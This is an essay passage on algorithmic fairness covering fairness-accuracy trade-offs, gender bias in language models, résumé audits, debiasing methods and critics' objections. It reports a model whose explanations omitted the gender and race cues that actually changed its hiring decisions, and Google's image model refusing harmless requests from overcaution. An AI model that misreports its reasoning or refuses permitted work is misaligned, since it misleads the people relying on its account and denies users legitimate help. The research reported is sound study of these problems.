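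When many models are equally accurate, an applicant rejected by one might have been accepted by another, so the decision looks arbitrary. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* reports the view that this becomes a serious problem mainly when many organisations use the same system, because they then all reject the same people.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

Choosing among existing models works only if one of them is fair enough. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested many models in four settings, three of which came from their work with governments. In each setting, a programme could help only a limited number of cases, and a model had to identify those most in need.

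| Setting | Cases selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Limited by staff | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 pupils | Pupils over the usual age and others |
| Help for school fundraising appeals, United States | 1,000 appeals | Poorer and richer schools |

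They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem, and fairness by recall, the share of cases with the problem that the programme reached. Recall is 1 minus the false rejection rate, so this is the definition of fairness Kearns uses most often.

Before any correction, disparities were large in every setting. In the Kansas project, recall was about 50 percent higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250 percent. In a first experiment on the Kansas data, all the models had a significant disparity, so picking the fairest one would not have solved the problem.

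Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the number of selected cases the same. They set the cut-offs on past data and tested them on later data, as a real programme would have to. Disparities fell substantially. Precision never changed by more than one percentage point, and they could not distinguish the change from chance in any of the four settings.

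Precision fell so little partly because changing the cut-offs swaps people near the margin, whose predicted risks are similar. Suppose that a programme replaces 50 of its 500 participants, each with a 52 percent chance of needing help, with 50 others who have a 48 percent chance. On average, it would reach two fewer people in need, which lowers precision by 0.4 points. The trade-off was much worse for the college with a shared cut-off, because each step down admitted 90 men who would fail along with 10 qualified women.

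These results fit Kearns's account of how unfairness arises better than they fit his emphasis on trade-offs. He said that a search for accuracy will produce a huge disparity in exchange for a minute gain, and here large disparities came with gains too small to detect. Giving up gains that small would barely reduce accuracy. His tautology still holds, since a constraint can't improve the lowest error on the data used to choose the model, but we can't tell from it how much accuracy would be lost.

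None of the four comparisons was by gender. El Salvador's education ministry had also asked about gender, but the researchers concentrated on pupils' age because the disparity by age was large. The method also requires each person's group as an input when it makes a decision, and lending law in the United States and Europe would generally forbid using gender this way.

At Brookings, Roth conceded that he and Kearns may talk about trade-offs too much. He was thinking of projects that could improve both accuracy and fairness by getting better data. Rodolfa and colleagues' finding goes further because they improved fairness without collecting better data and lost almost no accuracy.

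### When an omission must do harm

The strong reading can be proved in general only by assuming that neutrality and accuracy compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what follows from an assumption of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They study AI systems that pursue incomplete goals. They don't discuss gender, but the mathematics applies to any objective that leaves out something people value.

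In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and people are better off with more of each. A constraint limits what is possible, and each attribute uses up some of the room under it, as purchases use up a budget. The system's objective includes only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed room to increase an attribute that counts towards the objective, so the state would not be the best one available. The argument works however small the gain, which makes it a precise version of Kearns and Roth's "corner solutions".

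Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may still leave people better off overall if the gains elsewhere are large enough. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it does not. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each attribute matters less the more of it people already have. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes people's overall welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included.

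Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the value of the site is the sum of the four. No quantity can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. If all four start at 5, the total is 20. If the system then maximises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

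When the first theorem is applied to gender, accuracy is the attribute in the objective and neutrality is the one left out. The assumption about the constraint then means that a designer can always gain a little accuracy by giving up a little neutrality. This is a stronger form of premise 4, and the theorem does not prove it. The assumption is false for calibration, because correcting the scores of a misjudged group increases accuracy. For false rejection rates at the college with a shared cut-off, it is true when most applicants are men but false when men and women apply in equal numbers.

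The second theorem is harder to apply because most measures of neutrality have a worst possible value. For example, the gap between two false rejection rates cannot exceed 100 percentage points. This limits the harm from ignoring the gap, but the harm could still be serious, since a model could reject every qualified woman.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the system has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, since any gain in the objective is then a real gain. They consider this hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and unknown. Gender neutrality is easier to handle because a designer can name it in advance, but keeping it at its starting level would also preserve any initial inequality.

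## Language models: pronouns, hiring and overcorrection

Gender neutrality is much easier to define for a lending model than for a large language model, a program that continues or answers the text a user gives it. Kearns compares the two in his 2023 essay *Responsible AI in the generative era*. For the lending model, he would require the false rejection rates of men and women to be within, say, 1 percent of each other. For the language model, he imagines a sentence that begins "Dr. Hanson studied the patient's chart carefully, and then", and asks which pronoun should come next.

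One answer is that the model should write "he" and "she" about equally often, to avoid perpetuating the stereotype that doctors are men. But the same rule would have to cover nurses, firefighters, accountants and pilots, and Kearns points out that even this narrow idea of fairness soon becomes unwieldy to measure. Context can also make one pronoun the better choice, such as "he" after a mention of Dr Hanson's beard or "she" for a player in the Women's National Basketball Association. A model might also write about women in a slightly more negative tone, and existing tools for measuring sentiment are too crude to detect this.

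### Why a model copies the pronouns in its text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. As with word embeddings, the objective is the average log probability of the correct word. Suppose that in text like the sentence about Dr Hanson, the next pronoun is "he" 70 percent of the time. If the model gives "he" a probability of p, its average score on that pronoun is

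0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.7, where it equals −0.611. A neutral model, with p at 0.5, scores −0.693.

The difference barely affects the model's overall performance. If one word in a hundred is a pronoun of this kind, neutrality lowers the average score over all words by 0.0008. Kearns claims that a search will violate a social norm for an infinitesimal gain. That was too strong for a lender with a few thousand files, but it is nearly right for a language model, because developers train on so much text that they can detect very small differences.

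The same objective handles the bearded doctor and the basketball player correctly without extra instructions. Text about a bearded doctor almost always continues with "he", so the most accurate probability for "he" is close to 1. The objective causes problems only where past writers' habits are a poor guide to what the model should write.

If the model then picks each word at random according to its probability, it writes "he" 70 percent of the time. Users can make likelier words more frequent by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "he" rises to 84 percent. Near zero, the model almost always writes "he", which is the same amplification that occurs when a program must choose a single label for a photograph.

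### A second objective

After this first stage, developers usually train the model again on human preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train a reward model to predict these judgements. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, set out the standard method. The reward model gives each answer y a number r(y), and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

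1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The language model then learns to write answers with high rewards, subject to a penalty for departing from the original model:

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. For Dr Hanson, this gives

odds of "he" = (0.7 / 0.3) × exp((r_he − r_she) / β)

If the reward is the same for both pronouns, "he" stays at 70 percent. If the reward for "she" is higher by 0.85β, perhaps because the judges disliked stereotypes, the two pronouns become equally common. If it is higher by 1.5β, "he" falls to 34 percent. The reward model may also give "she" a higher reward when the description suggests a man. If the original model gave "he" a 99 percent probability for the bearded doctor, a difference of 1.5β would make the new model write "she" about 4 percent of the time.

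The second objective, like the first, leaves out gender neutrality. Developers train the reward model only to predict people's judgements accurately, so Kearns and Roth's argument applies to it too. But the result can now favour either sex, depending on what the judges liked.

### Résumé audits that found a tilt towards women

Kearns recommends testing a language model for the particular task it will do, which makes a narrow definition of fairness possible again. Hiring is the task researchers have tested most. They give a model the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the results. Because the two sets of résumés are identical apart from the names, a model that ignored the names would satisfy statistical parity and equal false rejection rates at once. The theorems about conflicting definitions therefore don't justify a gap between the two sets of results.

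An, Huang and colleagues created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with random work experience, education and skills, and names that suggested a gender and a race. They had five models score the résumés from 0 to 100: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3-70b. All five gave women higher scores than men (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). The average difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.45 points.

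The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo's treatment of three groups with its treatment of white men. The last column assumes that an employer considers only the roughly 35 percent of applicants who score at least 80.

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

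Differences of less than half a point matter because many applicants score close to the threshold. An audit of gender alone would have shown the advantage for women but missed the penalty for Black men, which appeared in most of the models.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and had them choose a candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again. Over 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. This means that, for every 100 pairs of CVs, there were about 14 more in which a model chose the woman both times than in which it chose the man both times. Every model favoured women by more than chance would explain.

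The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman. It grew to 58.9 percent when each CV stated the candidate's gender as well as the name. Women's advantage was negligible when the models rated each CV separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and it was not significant for any single model.

These two results are compatible. When candidates are about equally good, a model loses no accuracy by choosing either, so a very slight preference can determine which one it picks. The order of the candidates, which is also irrelevant, influenced the models more than gender did. They picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8 percent of comparisons, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8 percent of comparisons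 between a man and a woman.

Language models wrote Rozado's CVs, which were similar in quality, so the tilt might be smaller among real applicants, who differ more. Another audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), reports a less uniform pattern, with gaps that varied with the platform, the type of résumé and the combination of race and gender. Some gaps exceeded two standard deviations, partly because the models gave almost the same score every time, which made the standard deviation very small.

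### Where the tilt may come from

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women, as well as candidates who were not white. They suspect the cause is the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases. An and colleagues mention the same possibility, and another possible cause, the views overrepresented in internet text. Rozado leaves the question open.

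One of his findings fits the idea of a correction added to older stereotypes. The models chose women more often in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), and carpentry was the only profession in which the tilt towards women was not statistically significant. The formula for Dr Hanson's pronoun would produce this pattern if preference training multiplied the odds of choosing a woman by about the same factor in every profession. The models would then choose women more often in every profession but keep the differences between professions that they had learned from text. This is only a possible explanation, and researchers would need to compare the same models before and after preference training to test it.

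### Telling a model to be fair

An employer might instruct the model not to discriminate. This worked in early tests, but Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that it often failed once the prompt resembled real hiring. They tested four instructions against bias, using résumés from the information technology industry. The strictest explicitly forbade both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

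With a simple prompt, the instructions reduced bias almost to zero. The researchers then added details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences always favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, though the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

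The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the most obvious possible cause, the phrases about diversity in the description of Meta's culture.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for women and for Black candidates 10 to 11 percent more often. The researchers examined the 63 résumés for which changing the name and pronoun changed the decision, and none of the model's reasoning mentioned race or gender. For example, the model accepted Tamika Williams for having 20 years of experience and transferable skills, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

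### Changing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method has three steps at each layer.

1. Run the model on invented texts that are alike except that some concern men and others women. Average the activations for each group, and take the difference between the averages to find a gender direction u, which the researchers rescale to length 1.
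2. Find b, the point halfway between the two groups' averages along that direction.
3. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the halfway point:

   v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

They do the same for race. The method resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction of word embeddings, except that theirs set the gender component to zero. Doing that here made some models unable to give valid answers.

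In four models with publicly available weights, the edit reduced bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to below 1. It also removed most of the bias that arose when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Editing a model is therefore much like removing gender and its proxies from the information a lender sees, whereas instructing a model is more like asking the lender to disregard gender.

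The edit has drawbacks. On a standard test of general knowledge, three of the models lost about 1 percentage point or less, but the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7. In the realistic setting, the edit also raised that model's acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equal-sized groups would change the overall rate by at most 6 points, so the edit probably affected other parts of the judgement too. An employer also needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models do not normally provide.

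### Lower pay and less experience

The tilt towards women doesn't always extend to pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of LLaMA 2, 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. They asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay. Across all the models, women were 14.46 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average.

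The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, in a version of the test that told the model to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion. Averaged over all industries, Mistral's gap was less than 3 cents. Neither the diversity instruction nor asking the models to explain their answers reliably reduced bias, and asking for explanations made the models up to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone.

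Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question carries an obvious risk of bias. This could explain the difference between hiring and pay if developers had focused more on hiring, but the experiment did not test that.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

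The researchers then had the model score the résumés from 1 to 100. It gave its highest scores to older men but rated young women above young men. Each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, which comes to 1.2 points over 30 years. Auditors could therefore find a tilt towards women if they tested only young applicants, or towards men if they tested only older ones.

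Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. Language models trained on internet text had learned the same stereotype. In GPT-2 Large, an older model, the more strongly a social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

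A model that predicts this text accurately will therefore be wrong about the people the text describes. Its training objective rewards accuracy about the wrong thing, as happened with the health product that predicted costs instead of illness. A model more accurate about the actual workforce would treat men and women more alike.

### What a tilt towards women does to the argument

The audits support the weak reading of Kearns and Roth's argument, that accuracy does not guarantee neutrality. A model can accurately predict text or human judgements without treating two names on the same résumé alike, and many models treat them differently.

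The results also suggest that a model's bias does not always repeat past disadvantage. A model trained on decades of text about male engineers might be expected to mark women down, as Amazon's résumé screener did. Roth's point that learning algorithms have no reason to remove bias from their data still holds, but preference training adds data about which answers people approve of, and this can push the model the other way.

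The audits provide much less evidence about the strong reading, that accuracy tends to destroy neutrality, because none of them had data on how well the candidates would have done the job. A tilt towards women could be accurate. In the credit data, women repaid more often than men with otherwise identical files, so a model that favoured them predicted better. But if the hiring models had learned something similar about women's work, their preference should not depend on whether the prompt includes a description of the company.

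All these audits used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have replaced most of those, so the audits' figures may not hold for the models employers use in late 2026.

### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added a tool for creating pictures of people to its Gemini app, then suspended this function three weeks later. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" after the tool produced images that misrepresented the race of historical figures.

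In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had adjusted the tool to show a range of people. Its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity "or any other characteristic". But the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for a white veterinarian or for people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests.

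The complaints were about race, but Kearns had described the same mistake with pronouns the year before. A varied set of people is a sensible default when a request doesn't specify their characteristics, just as "he" and "she" may both suit a doctor who isn't otherwise described. But the same rule produces errors when the context already specifies those characteristics. Google had set a fairness aim without adequately specifying when it should apply.

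The case is therefore a warning about incomplete definitions of fairness, not a reason for developers to leave fairness out. A tool that only imitated its training pictures might have drawn historical figures more accurately while making every football player look alike. Raghavan describes the exceptions as clear, which suggests that testing on historical requests could have revealed the problem before launch. He promised extensive testing before the function returned. He does not explain how Google made the adjustment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in the training, in hidden instructions or in both.

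### Putting fairness into the reward

Choi and colleagues add a fairness constraint to the reward model itself. They are concerned that some groups contribute more judgements than others, and that some judges are prejudiced. If most judgements come from men, a reward model that minimises its average error will fit men's preferences better, for the same reason that the college's cut-off suited its larger group.

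Their method, FARO, keeps the usual objective but limits differences between groups. In its simplest form, the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred must be nearly the same for women's judgements as for men's, and likewise for other groups. An adjustable penalty enforces this limit, as in the college example. Other versions compare error rates, or compare groups only among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

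The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records who expressed them. They then used the rewards to answer multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to identify the person they ask about, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The table shows the results on these questions for the simplest version of FARO. A bias score of zero means the answers do not lean towards stereotypes.

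| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Bias fell in all three models, and only Gemma-2 lost accuracy on these questions. In a second experiment, each model wrote ten replies to a prompt and the reward model picked the best. With the version of FARO that compares error rates, the chosen replies from Gemma-2 were on average 19 percent as toxic as its ordinary ones. For the other two models, the chosen replies were still more than 90 percent as toxic as the ordinary ones.

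This is encouraging but preliminary evidence. The models are small, and the BBQ scores cover stereotypes about disability, religion and other characteristics as well as gender. The BBQ comparison uses the original language model as its baseline, not a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preferences themselves. In both experiments the reward only selected among answers, whereas developers normally use it to retrain the language model.

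Choi and colleagues offer a theorem that a model retrained with the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one retrained with an ordinary reward, apart from a small margin of error. This cannot be true of every kind of neutrality. In the Dr Hanson example, a reward that treats the two pronouns alike leaves "he" at 70 percent, while an ordinary reward that happens to favour "she" by 0.85β makes them equally common. A neutral reward adds no new bias, but it leaves in place whatever the model learned from its text.

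## The remedy: writing fairness into the algorithm

If an algorithm's results need not be fair unless its instructions require fairness, the obvious response is to add that requirement. Kearns and Roth want to fix algorithms "from the inside", as the Cato Institute's review quotes them, instead of relying on regulators to deal with the damage afterwards. The weak reading of their argument, that accuracy does not guarantee neutrality, is reason enough to try this. But someone can accept that reading and still think the remedy does too little or does harm.

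### From a value to a number

For a model that screens job applicants, the proposal has five steps:

1. Name the group to protect and the harm to prevent, such as women and the rejection of qualified applicants.
2. Choose a definition that turns the harm into a number, such as the gap between women's and men's false rejection rates.
3. Add the definition to the learning problem as a constraint, as the college did.
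4. Repeat the training with stricter and looser limits, and plot the fairness-accuracy frontier.
5. Let society choose a point on the frontier.

Computer scientists can carry out steps 3 and 4, but the other steps depend on values. Kearns and Roth say least about the last step, and the Cato Institute's reviewer was disappointed that the book's short final chapter fell back on a "case-by-case" approach. In Scientific American, Kearns and Roth argued that companies can improve their algorithms without waiting for new laws if they have the will. But a company that acts alone chooses its own point on the frontier. Kearns and Roth do want outside checks, and Penn Engineering quotes their call for a way to "systematically discover" bad behaviour before it causes large-scale harm.

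### Why privacy is the model

Kearns and Roth cite differential privacy, a mathematical definition of what it means to protect the people in a data set, as a success. It replaced the practice of removing names, which failed for much the same reason as gender-blindness. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released records of state employees' hospital visits with the names removed. The Cato Institute's review retells how Latanya Sweeney, then a doctoral student, found the governor's records. Six people in the data shared his birthday, and only one of them lived in his postcode. Deleting names left other information that identified people, just as deleting gender leaves proxies for it. Kearns and Roth conclude that in both cases designers should constrain an algorithm's outputs rather than its inputs.

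A survey about tax evasion shows how differential privacy works. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has evaded tax says yes 75 percent of the time, and someone who hasn't says yes 25 percent of the time, so anybody who said yes can plausibly blame the coin. The researchers can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of people have evaded tax, the expected share of yes answers is

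0.25 + 0.5p

so 35 percent saying yes implies that about 20 percent have done it.

A method is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by no more than a chosen factor. Here the factor is 3, because 75 is three times 25. The protection makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 people, chance typically moves it by about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everybody told the truth. A higher share of truthful answers would give a better estimate but less privacy, so the designer can plot this trade-off as a frontier and let others choose a point on it.

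Kearns and Roth admire this definition because it is precise, adjustable and useful, although it doesn't cover everything people mean by privacy. Within about 15 years, it went from a mathematical idea to a widely used technology. Brookings gives the 2020 US census as an example. Its use there led to a dispute with users of census statistics who wanted more accuracy. Kearns and Roth regard this dispute as an early case of the negotiations that fairness will require.

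Kearns and Roth concede that fairness will be messier than privacy, since its definitions conflict with one another. Another difference makes the comparison less encouraging. Differential privacy limits what a data set reveals about any one person but deliberately leaves correlations across the population intact. With gender, those correlations are often the problem, since a lender can judge a woman by what other women did.

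Differential privacy also gives a guarantee, though a weaker one, when analyses are combined. If people answer the survey question twice, the factor is at most 3 × 3 = 9. Chouldechova and Roth report in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) that fairness has no such general rule, and that a system built from fair parts may satisfy no fairness constraint. In advertising, for example, every bidder can bid fairly and the auction can still distribute the advertisements unequally, as it did with the science careers advertisement.

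### Fair to women, unfair to older women

A fairness constraint protects only the groups specified in it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, the model accepts half of each gender and half of each race. It therefore satisfies statistical parity for both race and gender, yet it rejects every Black woman.

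In an invented example involving age and gender, a college has 400 applicants, 200 of whom are qualified, and can choose between two models.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Rejected by model A | Rejected by model B | Average if a coin toss picks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Younger women | 50 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Older men | 50 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Younger men | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

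Both models reject 20 percent of qualified women and 20 percent of qualified men. They also treat older and younger applicants equally. But model A rejects 40 percent of the qualified older women.

Kearns and colleagues therefore apply the constraint to every group g in a large collection, such as all combinations of the protected characteristics. They mainly study false positive rates. For false rejection rates, the condition is

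(share of applicants who are qualified members of g) × |FRR(g) − FRR(everyone)| ≤ γ

For older women under model A, this comes to 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025. The first factor is there because nobody can measure error rates reliably in a tiny group, but it also gives tiny groups little protection. With γ at 0.01, a model may reject every qualified member of a group if those members make up less than 1 percent of applicants.

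The collection can't include every possible group. Any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, so the method covers only groups that a fairly simple rule can describe. There may still be far too many to check one at a time, since twenty yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a mistreated group is essentially a learning problem. If a computer can predict a model's decisions better than chance from the protected characteristics alone, the model treats some describable group differently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve this problem in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data.

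Training becomes a game between a Learner, which chooses models, and an Auditor, which looks for mistreated groups. In the college example, it goes as follows:

1. The Learner picks the model with the lowest error. Suppose this is model A, which is wrong about 10 percent of applicants, while model B is wrong about 12 percent.
2. The Auditor finds the group with the largest violation, say older women.
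3. The Learner adds a penalty for rejecting qualified older women at an above-average rate. If the penalty is large enough, it now picks model B.
4. The Auditor examines the average of the models chosen so far. All four groups now have a false rejection rate of 20 percent, so it finds nothing to report and the game ends.

The result is a rule that chooses between the two models by coin toss, with an error of 11 percent. Unlike the method in the earlier admissions example, this one did not require anyone to list "older women" in advance.

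Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested the game on four data sets using simple linear models. They compared it with Agarwal and colleagues' method, which they applied to one protected characteristic at a time. On three of the data sets, the models from this simpler method had much more subgroup unfairness. A designer who asks for fairness between women and men therefore should not assume that the model will automatically be fair to older women. It may still become somewhat fairer to them, since on all but one data set, reducing disparities in single characteristics also reduced subgroup disparities.

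The fairness constraint reduced accuracy more on some datasets than on others. One task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. Without the constraint, the worst fairness violation was 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a tenth of the population. Training with the constraint reduced it to below 0.005, but error rose from 12 to 16 percent. On records of 396 students, the constraint eliminated the measured unfairness while error rose by only 2 percent.

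The game was sometimes slow to settle. In the crime data, the first model too often wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent. By the seventh round the bias had reversed, and the swings then became smaller over hundreds of rounds. On the Adult income data, the game had still not settled after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured all their results on the training data, so the models may be less fair to people outside that data.

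### Who chooses the groups

Someone still has to decide which characteristics to protect. Chouldechova and Roth ask whether the list should include features that seem harmless on their own, such as styles of clothing, but matter in combination with race or gender. A hiring company might never think to check how its model treats women returning from a career break.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes paying outsiders to find groups for which a company's model is less accurate than it could be, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. An outsider submits a description of a group together with a model that is more accurate for that group. If the new model is also more accurate for the group on separate data, the company uses it for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else.

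Suppose that women returning from a career break make up 5 percent of applicants, and that the new model reduces their error rate from 30 to 20 percent. The overall error rate then falls by half a percentage point. If every repair must reduce the overall error rate by at least a tenth of a point, a model that starts at 10 percent needs at most 100 repairs. Each repair improves both accuracy and fairness, as correcting scores group by group did.

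The bounty scheme works only if the company may treat groups differently, which lending law often forbids. It also measures accuracy against the recorded outcome. If past recruiters rated these women unfairly low, an outsider could win a bounty for a model that predicts those unfair ratings more accurately.

### What the critics accept

Some of the evidence in earlier sections counts against the diagnosis, such as the proof that accurate scores are nearly calibrated for women and men. The critics discussed below mostly do not dispute it. Narayanan, who helped to show that word embeddings absorb stereotypes, is one of the harshest. Yet in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he agrees that an organisation has to state its goals explicitly when an algorithm makes its decisions, whereas human officials can leave them unstated. He also accepts that a small number of cases,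 including Amazon's résumé screener and Facebook's advertisements, can reasonably be described as discrimination by an algorithm.

They object to the remedy. Some would use a different mathematical rule, and others doubt that any rule can make an algorithm fair.

### Constraints that hurt the people they should protect

Chouldechova and Roth mention earlier work by Corbett-Davies and others on how much welfare is lost when a designer imposes a fairness constraint. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues develop this criticism in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) with an example from medicine. They estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 American adults and assumed that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent. On that assumption, the best policy is to screen 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients.

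This violates statistical parity. It also violates equal error rates, because it misses 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with it. To miss 0.7 percent of cases in both groups, doctors would have to screen white patients whose risk is above 0.9 percent, but Asian patients only if their risk is above 2.5 percent. Some Asian patients who need the test would go without it, and some white patients would have a test that does them more harm than good.

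The example concerns race, but the same thing could happen to women applying for credit. In Andreeva and Matuszyk's car loan data, the model that used gender rejected a smaller share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. To equalise these rates, the bank would have to reject more creditworthy women, lend to riskier men, or both.

Approving more people does not always help them either. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, point out that a loan harms a borrower who later defaults. A lender could satisfy statistical parity by approving women who can't afford to repay. Weerts and her colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A gap in approval rates may be a useful warning, but forcing it to zero does not necessarily fix its cause.

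Kearns and Roth's best reply is that the diabetes example assumes the model accurately estimates the right thing. When the records are biased, a constraint can help the group it is meant to help. For example, requiring equal false rejection rates corrected the model trained on the ratings of Blum and Stangl's biased hiring manager. A designer therefore needs to know why a gap exists before deciding whether to close it.

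Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also use something like a frontier. In a simulated city, a programme has $10,000 for rides to court. Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The programme can get 730 more people to court if about 30 percent of the rides go to Black residents, or 710 if half of them do. The researchers don't think either choice is the single correct one. They differ from Kearns and Roth mainly in plotting how many people get to court instead of a model's error. A chart of error against a gap in error rates would not show that Asian patients were missing useful tests.

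### Fairness in the prediction or in the decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2018) argue in an economics paper, *Algorithmic Fairness*, that the designer should build the most accurate predictor possible regardless of fairness concerns, including gender if it helps. The designer should then choose the decision rule to suit society's values.

Suppose a college wants half of its 100 places to go to women. It does best by admitting the 50 women and 50 men most likely to succeed, and the most accurate predictor identifies them best. If the college wanted 60 women instead, it would change the cut-offs and keep the predictor. A less accurate predictor would only make it worse at choosing among the women and among the men. Wilms and Heitz's finding that the frontier consists of separate thresholds for each group supports this view.

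The philosopher Fabian Beigang makes a related distinction between predicting something about people fairly and allocating something to them fairly. A calibrated estimate of a woman's chance of repaying a loan can be a fair prediction even if the bank decides unfairly whom to refuse.

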